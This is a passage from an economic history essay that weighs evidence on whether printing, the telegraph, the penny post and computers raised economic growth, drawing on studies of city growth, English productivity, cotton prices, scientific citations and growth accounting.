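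When a printer of merchants' manuals died, the city's output of manuals rose and its population grew faster. In German cities, more of the people who were then at the age for advanced training later became prominent in middle-class occupations, though not in the Church or the nobility. The deaths of other kinds of printers had no effect on growth, which makes it less likely that epidemics explain the result by killing printers and changing city growth in other ways. The result is preliminary and concerns a small part of the book trade.

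### Why city growth need not add up to national growth

Dittmar calculates that printing accounted for 18% to 68% of the growth of European cities from 1500 to 1600. This is compatible with Clark's estimate that printing had a tiny effect on the whole economy, because migrants to cities came from elsewhere, and the country gained only the difference between what they produced in the city and what they had produced before.

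Suppose a country has 10 million people, 400,000 of them in cities that get presses, and the presses make those cities 21% larger than they would otherwise have been, adding 84,000 residents. If each new resident produces 50% more than they would have in a village, the country's output rises by as much as 42,000 more villagers would produce, or about 0.4%. With the 78% estimate, the gain is about 1.6%. Over a century, this adds between 0.004 and 0.016 percentage points a year to growth.

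Comparing cities can also exaggerate the effect of printing. If 10,000 people leave a city without a press for a city with one, the gap between the two widens by 20,000, although the country's urban population hasn't changed. Dittmar's range of 18% to 68% assumes that presses did not slow the growth of other cities, and he offers some evidence for this in a supplement. The comparison can also understate the effect if merchants in a city without a press bought manuals from elsewhere and so helped their own city grow faster.

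Deaths outnumbered births in cities, so moving more people into them tended to lower the national population. But the villagers who stayed had more land each and could raise more children, so under Malthusian conditions the villages would eventually fill again. City populations alone can't show which effect was larger. Dittmar also claims that the ideas and social groups behind modern growth developed in these cities, but his estimates for 1500 to 1600 don't test this.

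## Whether printing caused the Scientific and Industrial Revolutions

Printing may have had its largest effects after 1600, when Dittmar's main comparison of cities ends. On this view, the press gave scholars texts they could trust and compare, modern science grew out of those texts, and industry eventually grew out of science. As early as 1620, Francis Bacon wrote that printing, gunpowder and the compass had changed the state of the world. The historian Elizabeth Eisenstein quoted him at the head of an influential article on printing, as Kohl recalls in *The World of Early Printing and Vassar College*. If this view is right, any jump in growth caused by printing would have come long after Gutenberg.

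### Texts that readers could compare and correct

In *The Printing Revolution in Early Modern Europe*, Eisenstein stresses how unreliable handwritten books were. Scribes introduced errors as they copied texts, and a scholar might have only one copy to consult, with no sure way to know its date, title or author. He also had no uniform maps or chronologies to check it against.

Printing could make a text more accurate over time, whereas copying by hand added errors. If an astronomical table contains 1,000 figures and each scribe gets 1% of them wrong, about 96 are wrong after ten rounds of copying from copies. Another chain of ten copies has a different set of errors, so two astronomers can't tell whether they disagree about the sky or just have different tables. Printers make mistakes too, but every copy of an edition has the same ones, so a reader can report a wrong figure by page and the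 printer can correct it in the next edition. If each new edition removes half the errors, ten errors fall to about one after three more editions.

The Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe shows how scholars used such texts. In 1563, aged 16, he checked two sets of planetary tables against a close approach of Jupiter and Saturn. The older tables were wrong by about a month, and the newer ones, based on the work of Copernicus, by several days. He spent much of his life making better observations.

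Eisenstein called the stability of printed texts "a basic prerequisite for the rapid advancement of learning" (quoted in Working Library's *Typographical fixity*). Sixteenth-century scholars recovered what Greek scholars had known and soon surpassed it. Later generations could build on their work instead of collecting scattered fragments again, which may be why this revival of learning lasted when earlier ones had faded.

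But Eisenstein thought it much easier to show that printing standardised texts than to say how uniform texts changed laws, languages or ways of thinking. She wrote that theories about slow, uneven changes in learning are hard to test, and she warned against imagining that early printers produced anything like modern standard editions.

### Access costs beyond the price of a book

Mokyr (2005), in *The Intellectual Origins of Modern Economic Growth*, divides the cost of accessing knowledge into four parts: establishing that someone has it, finding the cheapest supplier, acquiring it, and checking that it is reliable. The press mainly cut the cost of acquiring it. Books became two thirds cheaper by 1500, but if the four parts cost the same at first, cutting the cost of acquisition by two thirds lowers the total by only 17%.

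Mokyr therefore says that printing in itself was "not decisive", since otherwise the Industrial Revolution might have come in the sixteenth century. He thinks the press reached its full potential only in the Enlightenment, when knowledge was also becoming easier to obtain and check in other ways. Scholars had begun to publish their methods along with their findings and to expect others to test them, which made the findings easier to check. Journals summarised new work, lending libraries spread, and authors gradually stopped writing in Latin. Knowledgeable people could also travel more easily. The coach from London to Edinburgh took 10 to 12 days in the mid-1750s and less than two days by 1836.

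Scholars and makers also had more contact with each other, and scholars came under growing pressure to answer questions from farmers, manufacturers, sailors and engineers. In 1735 the mathematician Colin MacLaurin worked out how to measure the molasses in irregularly shaped barrels, and gave customs officers simple formulas and tables that they used for many years. Bernard de Bélidor's *Architecture Hydraulique*, which began to appear in 1737, put into print much that engineers had known only from practice, and the leading British engineers John Smeaton, John Rennie and Thomas Telford all owned copies. Mokyr admits that many of the scholars' answers were useless or wrong. He thinks only some thousands of people, or perhaps a few tens of thousands, had to understand the new techniques, so low literacy is not a strong objection to his account.

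He claims that without a growing understanding of why techniques worked, improvements would have run out, as they had in earlier periods of growth. He doesn't claim that science produced the first industrial machines, and most of the important early inventions owed little to it directly.

### Information before industry

In *Singularity, part 2*, an essay published by the Foresight Institute, J. Storrs Hall suggests that each of Hanson's accelerations was the physical result of an earlier advance in information. Printing and science came before industry. Writing and what he calls "proto-writing", such as cave pictures and tally marks, came before farming. He expects computers and the Internet to play the same part in the next acceleration, and guesses that the economy will then double about once a year.

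The dates for farming don't support the rule. Writing came too late to have been the cause, and cave painting began tens of thousands of years before anyone farmed, too early for its coming first to be good evidence that it caused farming. That leaves industry as the only good example, so the rule adds nothing to the argument about printing.

### When English productivity began to grow

If printing had a late effect on growth, the date when growth began matters, and England has the best evidence. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, estimated English total factor productivity from 1250 to 1870. They could not infer productivity from wages alone, because plagues changed wages so much. The Black Death of 1348 and later plagues halved the population by 1450. The survivors had more land each, so they produced and earned more, even if nobody had found a better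 way to farm.

To remove this effect, Bouscasse and colleagues estimated how wages respond to population when productivity stays the same. In their simplest model:

real wage = constant × productivity / population^0.7

They calculated the exponent, 0.7, from the changes in wages and population between the 1340s and the 1360s, assuming that the Black Death dominated both. If productivity stays the same, halving the population then multiplies wages by 2^0.7, a 62% increase. England's wages and population were nearly the same in 1630 as in 1300, so its productivity had barely changed. After 1630, wages began to exceed the level the old curve gave for the same population, which means productivity was rising. If population grows by half and wages stay the same, for example, productivity must have risen by a factor of 1.5^0.7, or about 33%.

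Their fuller models add capital and let population respond to wages. The table shows average productivity growth per decade.

| Model | Before 1600 | 1600 to about 1800 | From about 1810 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and labour only | 0% | 4% | 19% |
| Capital added, land equally important throughout | 0% | 3% | 16% |
| Capital added, land less important after 1760 | 0% | 2% | 5% |

They prefer the last row. Coal-fired steam engines reduced the land needed to produce energy, and the estimated rise in output from 1% more land fell from 0.54% to 0.29% by 1860. In that case, much of the faster growth of the Industrial Revolution came from escaping the shortage of land, and a general growth of knowledge explains less of it. Knowledge is still part of the explanation, because people needed it to build steam engines.

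At 2% a decade, productivity takes about 350 years to double, and at 5% a decade about 140 years. The growth that began around 1600 was therefore very slow, and not a new growth mode by itself. The starting date is also uncertain. The simplest model gives a 59% chance that growth began before 1640 and a 73% chance that it began before 1680, although the fuller models strongly favour 1600. Bouscasse and colleagues considered only starting dates between 1550 and 1800, so they could not have found one in the first century of printing. But sustained growth from 1500 would be hard to reconcile with England's return in 1630 to its position in 1300.

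They name printing, and the literacy that followed it, as one possible cause. Others are the Reformation, the decline of feudalism, the rise of farmers with secure rights to their land, and foreign trade. London grew from 55,000 people in 1520 to 475,000 in 1670, probably because of trade. All these changes came in the right period, so the date can't show which of them mattered. The date is mainly evidence against explanations that start with the political settlement of 1688.

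The date also causes trouble for the argument that printing raised growth through science:

| Event | Date | Years after 1450 |
|---|---|---|
| Copernicus publishes his theory of the planets | 1543 | 93 |
| English productivity begins to grow | about 1600 | 150 |
| The English post opens to the public | 1635 | 185 |
| The first scientific journals appear | 1665 | 215 |
| Newton publishes the *Principia* | 1687 | 237 |
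| Watt patents his separate condenser | 1769 | 319 |
| English productivity growth speeds up | about 1810 | 360 |

Most of the science came too late to have started the growth that began in 1600. Eisenstein's and Mokyr's mechanisms could explain why growth continued and sped up, but if printing helped start it, it more likely did so through merchants' manuals or wider literacy.

### Book output and later growth

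Baten and van Zanden, in *Book Production and the Onset of Modern Economic Growth*, tested whether countries that published more books later had faster growth in real wages. They counted titles per head in Western Europe from the 1450s to 1800, including new editions but not straight reprints, and related the count in each half-century to the change in real wages by the next. Across 54 observations, countries with more books had faster wage growth, after allowing for starting wages, land, overseas trade, war and limits on rulers' power to seize property. A rise of one standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) in book output went with a rise of a little over half a standard deviation in wage growth.

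Wages might have driven the book trade instead, since better-paid people buy more books. To address this, Baten and van Zanden used literacy and still earlier book output as instruments, much as Dittmar used distance from Mainz. The link remained but became less certain. Chance alone would produce one that strong 4% to 9% of the time, depending on the version of the analysis. They also cite unfinished work by Péter Földvári, in which past book output helped predict wages but past wages did not help predict book output.

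The larger problem is that, as Bouscasse and colleagues found, wages are a poor guide to productivity in this period because population growth held them down. Including land per farm worker allows for some of this pressure, but probably not all of it.

They also compared book output between 1750 and 1800 with growth in output per person from 1820 to 1913 in a wider set of countries. The Netherlands published 538 titles a year per million people, Sweden 219, Britain 198, the United States 141, Japan almost 7 and China about 3. Each doubling of titles per head was associated with about 0.09 percentage points more growth a year, and book output accounted for 56% of the differences in growth. But the Netherlands published far more per head than Britain and industrialised later. Book output distinguishes Europe and North America from Asia better than it explains which rich country industrialised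 first, and Europe differed from Asia in many other ways.

### Scholars' letters

Letters provide a better test of Mokyr's idea that scholars and makers learned from each other. In 1635 the English government opened an existing postal network to the public. For *The Rise of the Knowledge Economy* (2026), Cervellati, Lazzaroni and colleagues collected about 56,000 letters among roughly 9,000 correspondents in England and Wales between 1570 and 1769. Their method, difference-in-differences, compares the change after a reform among those it affected with the change among everyone else over the same years.

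The reform substantially increased the number of letters, including those between scholars and professionals. Cervellati and colleagues also used a computer to sort about 30,000 letters by topic, and found that the reform increased correspondence about useful knowledge. Biographical records suggest that it increased innovation too. This is good evidence that cheaper exchange of knowledge mattered in England before industrialization, though surviving letters come disproportionately from famous people, and a count of innovations does not measure productivity.

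The evidence about the post is only indirect evidence about printing. England had had a press since 1476, so the post must have added something that printed books did not provide. Readers could write to authors with questions, which fits Mokyr's argument that printing lowered only some access costs.

The same kind of evidence can show how long such effects take. *The Republic of Letters and the Rise of the West* (Melillo, Pascali and colleagues, 2026) traces the network of scholars who wrote to each other across European borders, using an archive of 81,765 letters from 1600 to 1850. It divides Europe into 1,453 grid cells and records when each received its first letter from the network.

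Towns with promising scientists would have attracted letters anyway, so Melillo and colleagues relied on aristocratic families, which helped to spread the habit of corresponding. When new postal routes shortened the path between a local aristocrat and a relative already in the network, the aristocrat became more likely to join. The method assumes that this happened for reasons unrelated to local science.

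About thirty years after a cell joined the network for this reason, it had nearly twice as many applied scientists and inventors as it would otherwise have had. Melillo and colleagues found no rise beforehand or in the first decade, as one would expect if letters influenced the training of the next generation. Letters on science and technology were associated with more applied scientists, but letters on religion or philosophy were not. Editors interested in the leading figures of the Enlightenment compiled the archive, so the result may not hold for ordinary correspondence.

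### Printing in East Asia and the Ottoman Empire

Chinese printers were carving whole pages on wooden blocks by the ninth century. Bi Sheng made movable type from baked clay in the 1040s, and Korean monks printed a Buddhist book with metal type in 1377, more than 70 years before Gutenberg's Bible. Neither country had an industrial revolution of its own.

China prospered under the Song dynasty (960 to 1279), when printed books became common. Bouscasse and colleagues mention it as one of the pre-industrial periods of sustained growth that later faded. Printing may have contributed to that growth, but if so, it seems to have raised the level of output without permanently changing its growth rate.

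China's low output of books, at 3 titles per million people, could explain why printing had less effect there than in Europe. But this explanation weakens the case for the press as a cause, because whatever made Europeans write, print and buy so many more books would then be more important than the press. The gap was also probably smaller than the figures suggest, because a Chinese printer could store the carved blocks and print more copies years later without producing a new edition.

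The Ottoman Empire adopted printing late. Historians usually say that its rulers forbade Muslims to print in Arabic script, though Jewish, Armenian and Greek subjects ran presses. A press in Istanbul began printing Ottoman Turkish books in 1729, but it and its successors produced only about 33 titles in the rest of the century. Output started to rise after 1802, when the authorities allowed religious works.

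Printing started late and growth did not take off afterwards, as we would expect if printing caused growth. But few books appeared even after printing became legal, so the ban can't have been the only obstacle to printing. Too few people wanted the kinds of books the authorities allowed.

### What early books taught

European readers wanted religious books too. By some estimates about half of early books were religious, a higher share than Dittmar and Seabold found. Much later, useful knowledge was still a small part of what people read. Mokyr cites a study of French private libraries in which such works made up about 3.2% of the books. Even scientific papers mostly dealt with subjects of little use to early industry. In one index covering 1665 to 1800, 19% of papers were on astronomy and 18% on zoology, compared with 6% on chemistry and 4% on mechanics.

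Some economists think the religious books were important for growth. Catechisms and household manuals told readers to work hard, stay sober, keep their word and obey their masters. This mattered to employers, who had few ways to watch their workers. Religious books also gave printers a market before there was much technical knowledge to sell. In a model of this idea, moral teaching makes people more productive in both traditional and modern work, while technical education helps only in modern work. Under some assumptions, cheap moral books have to come first, because otherwise too few people move into modern work to create a market for technical books.

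The model explains the delay between printing and growth, and the small Ottoman output before 1802. East Asia is a problem for the model because printers there also began with religious texts and then produced a lot of moral instruction. The argument may still hold if European Protestants read differently, for instance by studying the Bible at home every day, but then it depends on Protestantism as well as print.

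According to one disputed series, the number of days English workers worked each year fell after the Black Death, recovered by the early seventeenth century and then kept rising. If this explained the productivity growth that Bouscasse and colleagues found, allowing for it should have lowered their estimate. Instead, the estimate rose slightly, to 3% a decade before 1800 and 6% afterwards. Moral teaching may have lengthened the working year, but to explain the growth in productivity it would have to have made people more honest or more skilled.

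Dittmar noted that industrial techniques spread mostly with skilled workers. Mokyr agrees that much practical knowledge travelled this way, and thinks books mattered less in mining and metalworking than in medicine, farming, instrument-making or chemistry. England attracted skilled immigrants fleeing religious persecution on the Continent. Printing helped spread the Reformation, which led to that persecution, so it may have brought new techniques to England without anyone learning them from a book.

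### Telling a long delay from coincidence

Printing came 150 years before faster growth if that growth began in 1600, and about 350 years before if it began with industry. Some advance in communication was likely to occur in so long a period. Europe had a major one roughly every 200 years, with paper in the thirteenth century, printing in the fifteenth, public post and scientific journals in the seventeenth, and the electric telegraph in the nineteenth. If such advances came at random at that rate, there would be at least one in the 350 years before any given date about 83% of the time, but in the 50 years before it only 22% of the time. So the fact that printing came before industry is, by itself, hardly any evidence that it caused industry.

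If printing had a delayed effect, the delay also needs explaining. In the equation for ideas, easier access raises growth at once, and the boost then fades unless there is feedback through population. The effect should therefore have been easiest to see in the sixteenth century, but English productivity was flat then. Slow growth in literacy or the difficulty of checking what books said could have delayed the effect.

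The delay measured for scholars' letters was about thirty years. At that rate, the argument needs five steps in a row to cover 150 years and nearly twelve to cover 350. In one possible chain of five, printing made texts reliable, reliable texts made science cumulative, scientific methods reached makers, makers improved their techniques, and better techniques raised productivity. Each step is plausible, but if the steps are independent, someone who is 80% confident in each should be only 33% confident in the whole chain.

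Comparing places is a better test than comparing dates, because even a slow cause should act sooner where it arrives sooner. Printing began in Germany, and by Baten and van Zanden's figures Belgium and Italy published the most books per head in the fifteenth century, while Britain was still near the bottom in the sixteenth. None of the early leaders was the first to industrialise. Britain and the Netherlands overtook them in about 1600, just as English productivity began to grow. This timing is consistent with books contributing to growth, but equally consistent with richer people buying more books.

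### Necessary, sufficient or neither

Printing was not enough to cause industrialisation, since Europe had it for at least 150 years, and China for much longer, without lasting growth. It is harder to say whether printing was necessary, because the Industrial Revolution began only once. Countries that industrialised later borrowed from Britain and already had presses, so there is no example of an industrial society that developed without print.

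Printing may have mattered more to some parts of the Industrial Revolution than to others. Skilled workers could have built early spinning machines and taught the technique in person. But without print, it would have been much harder to correct scientific tables over many editions or to supply engineers across Europe with the same handbook. If Mokyr is right that early inventions would have run into diminishing returns without the kind of knowledge in these tables and handbooks, printing mattered more for sustaining growth than for starting it.

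## The telegraph and cheap post

Britain's penny post and the transatlantic telegraph each began on a known date, whereas printing spread over decades. Economists can therefore compare letters, prices, trade and patents just before and just after each change to measure the value of cheaper or faster communication.

### Cotton prices across the Atlantic

A merchant who bought cotton in New York in 1865 had to guess what it would sell for in Liverpool. His latest news from there came by steamship and was about ten days old, and his cotton would take about as long to arrive, so he had to forecast the price about twenty days beyond his latest information. On 28 July 1866 engineers completed a working cable under the Atlantic, and the gap shrank to about eleven days. Earlier attempts over almost ten years had produced no lasting connection, so merchants could not have planned for the date.

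Steinwender (2018), in *Real Effects of Information Frictions*, used this sudden change to measure the value of faster news. She used the *New York Times* and the *Liverpool Mercury* to collect daily prices for the same grade of cotton, daily shipments between the two ports, and the dates when each city received news from the other. Her data cover 604 working days, about half of them before the cable opened.

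| | Year before the cable | Year after |
|---|---|---|
| Average age of news, in days | 10.0 | 1.3 |
| Average gap between Liverpool and New York prices, in pence per pound | 2.56 | 1.65 |
| Cotton shipped from New York to Liverpool, in bales a day | 460 | 632 |

The average price gap fell by 35% and its variance by 93%. Shipments rose. They also varied more from day to day, because merchants could now send more cotton when the Liverpool mills wanted it and less when they did not. Working from old news, merchants had underestimated demand in good times and overestimated it in bad times. These errors did not cancel out, because a merchant who thinks demand is very low can't cut shipments below zero.

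The American Civil War had ended only three months before the data begin, so a recovering cotton trade might have produced the same pattern. Steinwender's best evidence against this comes from steamships, which arrived early or late depending on the weather. Even before the cable opened, the two prices stayed closer together when the news was fresher. After it opened, they drifted apart again whenever it broke down. The size of the rise in shipments is less certain than the change in prices, because her model explains only part of the rise.

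### What the gain was worth

When the price gap is larger than the cost of shipping, merchants have sent too little cotton. Each extra bale would lower the Liverpool price a little, by an amount b, and raise the New York price a little, by an amount c, until the gap closed. The value lost by not sending those bales is the area of a triangle:

loss = gap² / (2 × (b + c))

The loss is proportional to the square of the price gap, so large gaps do disproportionate harm. A gap that alternates between 0 and 4 pence has the same average as a steady gap of 2 pence, but its average square is 8 rather than 4, so the loss is twice as large. For this reason Steinwender attributes about three quarters of the gain from the telegraph to steadier prices and a quarter to the smaller average gap.

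Steinwender estimates the total gain from the cable at 8% of the annual value of American cotton exports, with a range of 4% to 13%. If the other cotton ports gained as much as New York and no other product gained anything, this comes to about 3% of all American exports. If exports were worth 7% of American output, a plausible share for a large country that consumed most of what it produced, the gain was about 0.2% of national output. Output per person grew by about 1.75% a year in the decades after 1870, so the gain equaled about six weeks of ordinary growth. Part of it also went to British mills and their customers, since her calculation includes gains to buyers as well as sellers.

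This is a low estimate, because other goods and other routes may have gained too. If American exports and imports together were worth 14% of output, an 8% gain on all of them would come to 1.1% of output. Britain depended much more on trade. If its exports and imports together were worth half its output, the same 8% gain would come to 4% of output, or three to four years of growth at the British rate.

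These would still be one-time gains. The cable cut the delay by almost nine days, leaving only 1.3 days for later inventions to remove. The cotton itself still crossed the ocean at the speed of a ship.

### Trade in other goods

Evidence from other markets suggests that an 8% gain on all trade is too generous. *Information and Price Convergence* (Andrabi, Bharat and Kuehlwein, 2021) finds that telegraphs narrowed differences in wheat and rice prices between districts of British India from 1862 to 1920. In England, the telegraph had little room to narrow wheat price differences. Liam Brunt and Edmund Cannon's research, summarised in NHH's *The Big Impact of Small Change* (2026), dates full integration of English wheat markets to the 1830s, before the electric telegraph was in commercial use.

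The telegraph's effect on the volume of international trade is disputed. Bottomley and Varian (2024), in *Information costs and trade*, compared the dates when countries joined the telegraph network with British exports to each country from 1849 to 1890. They found no statistically significant effect outside the British Empire, and they argue that earlier estimates were implausibly high. This doesn't contradict Steinwender, who studied only cotton on one route and found a gain that came mostly from better timing. But it makes cotton look like an unusually favourable case.

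A cable also helped merchants only if it brought them news. *Information in the First Globalization* (2021) finds that trade rose by 30% more between countries that had both a telegraph link and a news agency than between countries that had only the link.

### Capital markets

The telegraph seems to have changed finance more than trade. Studies by Garbade and Silber, and by Hoag, found that once a telegraph line connected two financial markets, their prices for identical securities moved much closer together. Some of the change after the Atlantic cable may have had another cause, because American finances were stabilizing after the Civil War at the same time.

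Wache (2023), in *Information Flows and Global Capital Allocation*, studied new investment instead, using the money that borrowers in 33 countries raised on the London Stock Exchange between 1865 and 1914. Countries that attracted investors might also have attracted cables, so he used the ruggedness of the seabed, which delayed some cables, as an instrument, just as Dittmar used distance from Mainz. He estimates that a new cable raised the flow of British capital to a country's private borrowers by 100% to 200%, while joining the gold standard was associated with a rise of about 40%.

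Railways and public utilities, which had little direct use for international telegrams, gained about as much as firms that had more use for them. British newspapers also published more articles about a country after a cable reached it, and Wache thinks investors were responding partly to this news.

Comparing connected countries with unconnected ones can exaggerate the gain from a doubling of investment, as comparing cities with and without presses can exaggerate the gain from printing. British savers had a limited amount to invest, so some of the money that went to a newly connected country would otherwise have earned a return elsewhere.

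### The penny post

Trade and finance move existing goods and savings to better uses, so the British postal reform of 1840 is better evidence on whether cheaper communication produces new ideas. At the time, few people could communicate over long distances except by letter, and scientists wrote constantly. More than 4,900 letters from the physicist Michael Faraday's correspondence survive.

Before the reform, the price of a letter depended on the distance the carrier travelled and the number of sheets, and the recipient usually paid. One sheet cost 4 pence for up to 15 miles, 6 pence for 20 to 30 miles and 10 pence for 120 to 170 miles. Three sheets from London to Edinburgh cost 39½ pence, between a tenth and a fifth of a professor's daily wage. From 10 January 1840, a letter of up to half an ounce cost one penny to send anywhere in the country, and three sheets from London to Edinburgh cost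 two pence. The number of letters rose from 73 million in 1839 to 151 million in 1840 and 312 million in 1850.

John Henslow, the botanist who had taught Charles Darwin, used the new post to organise experiments by Suffolk farmers. He sent out 100 printed copies of instructions for a trial, and told the reformer Rowland Hill in 1843 that he could never have kept up the resulting correspondence at the old postal rates.

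Such effects can be measured because the old price of a letter rose with distance. When postage fell to a penny everywhere, the price fell most for letters between distant towns. Hanlon, Heblich and colleagues (2022), in *A Penny for Your Thoughts*, mapped 618 post offices and the roads between them to work out the old price for every pair of towns, then checked whether the pairs with the largest savings also exchanged more knowledge.

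Their first measure was citations in the *Philosophical Transactions*, Britain's leading scientific journal, from 1830 to 1849. Authors then cited people by name, so research assistants had to work out who each scientist was and where he lived. Hanlon and colleagues estimate that before the 1840 reform, doubling the postage between two scientists' towns went with about 56% fewer citations between them. After the reform, pairs of towns whose postage had been twice as high had only about 22% fewer. The reform removed around 70% of the penalty, and distance itself may account for the rest.

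This is strong evidence that scientists drew on more distant colleagues, but it doesn't show that they made more discoveries. The method controls for the number of citations each town's authors made in each decade and measures only where those citations went. Hanlon and colleagues considered counting articles instead, but the journal published too few for a reliable test.

Patents are closer to economic output. Hanlon and colleagues linked 7,172 patents from England and Wales to post towns and calculated how much the reform improved each town's access to people elsewhere, giving more weight to places that were populous and easy to reach. They controlled for population and the spread of the railways, and left out London, which produced far more patents than anywhere else. Towns whose access improved by one standard deviation more produced 2.2% to 3.3% more patents in the 1840s.

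The patent result is much weaker than the citation result. It is significant only at the 10% level and disappears without the controls for population and transport. It also can't capture any benefit that all towns shared equally. Patents per town outside London rose by roughly 80% between the 1830s and the 1840s, but industry, railways and more favorable court decisions were all encouraging patents in those years. A patent cost at least four times the average person's annual output, so many small improvements never appear in the data.

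Suppose, generously, that the reform raised the output of new ideas by 10% everywhere. If output per person was growing at 1.3% a year, all of it from new ideas, growth would have risen to a little over 1.4%. In Jones's version of the idea production function, it would then have drifted back toward 1.3%.

### Growth before and after

Cheaper communication therefore affected markets and invention, but the effects barely show in national growth rates. The table uses Maddison's estimates, which are split into periods at 1870, four years after the Atlantic cable.

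| Average growth a year | 1820 to 1870 | 1870 to 1913 |
|---|---|---|
| British output | 2.1% | 1.9% |
| British output per person | 1.3% | 1.0% |
| American output | 4.2% | 3.9% |
| American output per person | 1.3% | 1.8% |

British growth slowed even though Britain should have gained most from the telegraph and cheap post. It had the penny post, led the world in making telegraph equipment and was the hub of the international network. Export growth also fell, from 4.5% a year between 1854 and 1872 to 1.9% between 1872 and 1902 (Varian 2022, *Britain's exports during the late-Victorian era*). Economic historians disagree about how much of the export slowdown was due to foreign tariffs.

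In the United States, output per person grew half a percentage point faster after 1870, partly because the Civil War had held down growth in the earlier period. Total output grew slightly more slowly after 1870 because population growth slowed. Even if the telegraph had caused the whole rise in output per person growth, the rise would have been far too small to count as a new growth mode. The comparison is also imperfect because both countries had domestic telegraph lines well before 1870.

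For the world as a whole, growth in output per person did rise, from about 0.5% a year before 1870 to 1.3% afterwards by Maddison's figures, mostly because more countries were industrialising. The telegraph may have helped. Steinwender cites Clark and Feenstra's argument that it made production techniques easier to transfer between countries. A country that adopts existing techniques can grow quickly for decades, but the boost lasts only until it has caught up.

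### Whether the telegraph kept growth going

One could argue that the growth rate would have fallen without the telegraph. Steady growth may have depended on one level effect after another, as it may have in the twentieth century, and the telegraph could have been one of them as the gains from the first railways and spinning machines faded.

The trade estimates put a rough limit on how much the telegraph could have contributed in this way. Spread over the 43 years from 1870 to 1913, a gain of 4% for Britain, the generous estimate, would offset a slowdown of about 0.09 percentage points a year. The generous estimate for the United States, 1.1%, would offset less than 0.03 points. So if growth was about to fall by half a point, better-informed trade could not have prevented the fall.

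The defender would have to rely on effects that these calculations leave out. Britain's railways used the telegraph for signalling from the 1840s, so part of what economists credit to railways may be due to the telegraph. Within a few years of the cable, cotton merchants began trading futures, which are contracts to buy or sell later at a fixed price. They also needed smaller stocks, and stocks in Liverpool roughly halved in relative terms. Better use of British savings may have mattered more than all of these.

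The best test, as for printing, would be to compare places that were connected at different times. Hanlon and colleagues cite research by Rogowski and others, which found that countries and American counties with better access to the post developed faster. But a government able to run a good postal service probably did other useful things as well. For the telegraph, researchers could apply Wache's method to output as well as investment. If countries with smoother seabeds got their cables earlier and then grew faster for longer than it takes to catch up, the telegraph would have had a larger effect than the cotton trade suggests.

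## Computers and the productivity paradox

Official statisticians have measured American output and hours worked since 1947, so the computer's effect on growth should be much easier to find than the telegraph's. In *We'd Better Watch Out*, the economist Robert Solow (1987) reviewed a book on American manufacturing for the *New York Times Book Review*. The book claimed that programmable machines had revolutionised the factory, but that there was no need to show a break in past productivity growth. Solow called this a cop-out. He pointed out that what everyone felt to be a technological revolution had come with slower productivity growth everywhere, including Japan. "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics," he wrote, and economists have called the problem the productivity paradox ever since.

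### Fast, slow, fast, slow

Output per hour in American business grew quickly after the Second World War but slowed after 1973, according to the Federal Reserve's *Change in Output per Hour, 1948-2007*. Growth revived in the mid-1990s, as the Internet spread, and Gordon and Sayed (2024) put it at 3.3% a year for 1996 to 2004. It then fell back to about 1.5%, according to the San Francisco Fed's Economic Letter *Productivity During and Since the Pandemic* (2024). Growth has averaged 2.2% a year since late 2019, according to the latest official figures, reported in The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026).

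| Period | Growth of output per hour, % a year | Doubling time in years | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1948–1973 | 2.7 | 26 | Federal Reserve |
| 1974–1995 | 1.5 | 47 | Federal Reserve |
| 1996–2004 | 3.3 | 21 | Gordon and Sayed |
| 2005–2019 | about 1.5 | 47 | FRBSF Economic Letter |
| Late 2019 to autumn 2026 | 2.2 | 32 | The Tribune |

The rows come from different editions of the data and cover slightly different parts of the economy. For example, the Federal Reserve's older table would give about 2.9% for 1996 to 2004. But the order of fast and slow periods is the same in every source.

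Total factor productivity shows the later swings too. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026), it grew by 0.9% a year in the 1990s, 1.3% from 2000 to 2007, 0.6% from 2007 to 2019 and 1.0% from 2019 to 2025.

### How fast computing got cheaper

In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, Nordhaus estimated that computing had improved by a factor of 1.7 trillion to 76 trillion since people did it by hand, depending on the standard of comparison. Most of the improvement came after a break in the trend around the Second World War.

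The 53% yearly fall in the cost of computing that his later paper gives for 1940 to 2014 can't be literally right. Over 74 years, it would cut the cost by a factor of more than 10^24, which is billions of times larger than the fall he estimates. The two papers agree if 53% is the yearly rise in the amount of computing a dollar buys, since 1.53^74 is about 46 trillion. On that reading, the cost fell by about 35% a year and halved roughly every 20 months.

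Computing has not become cheaper at a steady pace. In *Information Technology and the U.S. Economy*, the Harvard economist Dale Jorgenson notes that chipmakers moved from a three-year to a two-year product cycle in 1995, and warns that the resulting acceleration could be temporary. But computing kept getting cheaper after productivity growth slowed again. In *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, Coyle and Hampton (2023) found that its cost fell rapidly until the mid-2010s, when the decline slowed, about ten years too late to explain the productivity slowdown.

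Computing became much cheaper while productivity growth was slow before 1995, faster until 2004 and slow again afterwards. Any explanation of the paradox therefore has to cover more than the computers themselves and include what firms did with them.

### Growth accounting

Economists measure the computer's contribution with growth accounting, which extends Solow's subtraction by splitting capital into types:

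growth of output per hour = contributions of each type of capital + contribution of workers' skills + growth of total factor productivity

The contribution of each type of capital is its share of total income multiplied by the growth in its amount per hour worked.

The contribution of computers to growth depends on their share of income, which is larger than their value suggests because they lose value quickly. In a hypothetical economy, firms own computers worth 2% of a year's output. A computer that costs $1,000 may be worth only $700 a year later, and its owner also wants a return of about 5%, so it has to earn $350 in that year to be worth buying. Computers therefore earn 35% of 2%, or 0.7% of all income. If computing power per hour worked grows by 35% a year, computers add 0.7% × 35, or about 0.25 percentage points, to growth.

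Office buildings worth the same amount hardly lose value, so they need to earn perhaps 8% a year. Their stock might grow by 2% a year, which would add about 0.003 percentage points to annual growth.

If computers are now worth 4% of output and computing power grows by 45% a year, their contribution rises to 0.63 points. Growth speeds up by almost 0.4 points, although computers still earn only 1.4% of income. Making computers adds nearly another 0.4 points if the industry produces 1.5% of output and its own productivity rises by 25% a year.

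Oliner and Sichel (2000), in *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s*, did this calculation with American data. Growth sped up by roughly one percentage point between the first and second halves of the 1990s, and they attributed about two thirds of that to the growing use of information technology and faster progress in making computers. Using the same method, they had earlier found only a modest effect up to the early 1990s. Jorgenson and Kevin Stiroh also credited information technology with much of the revival. They found faster growth of total factor productivity in the industries that made the equipment, but little sign that it had spread to the industries that used it.

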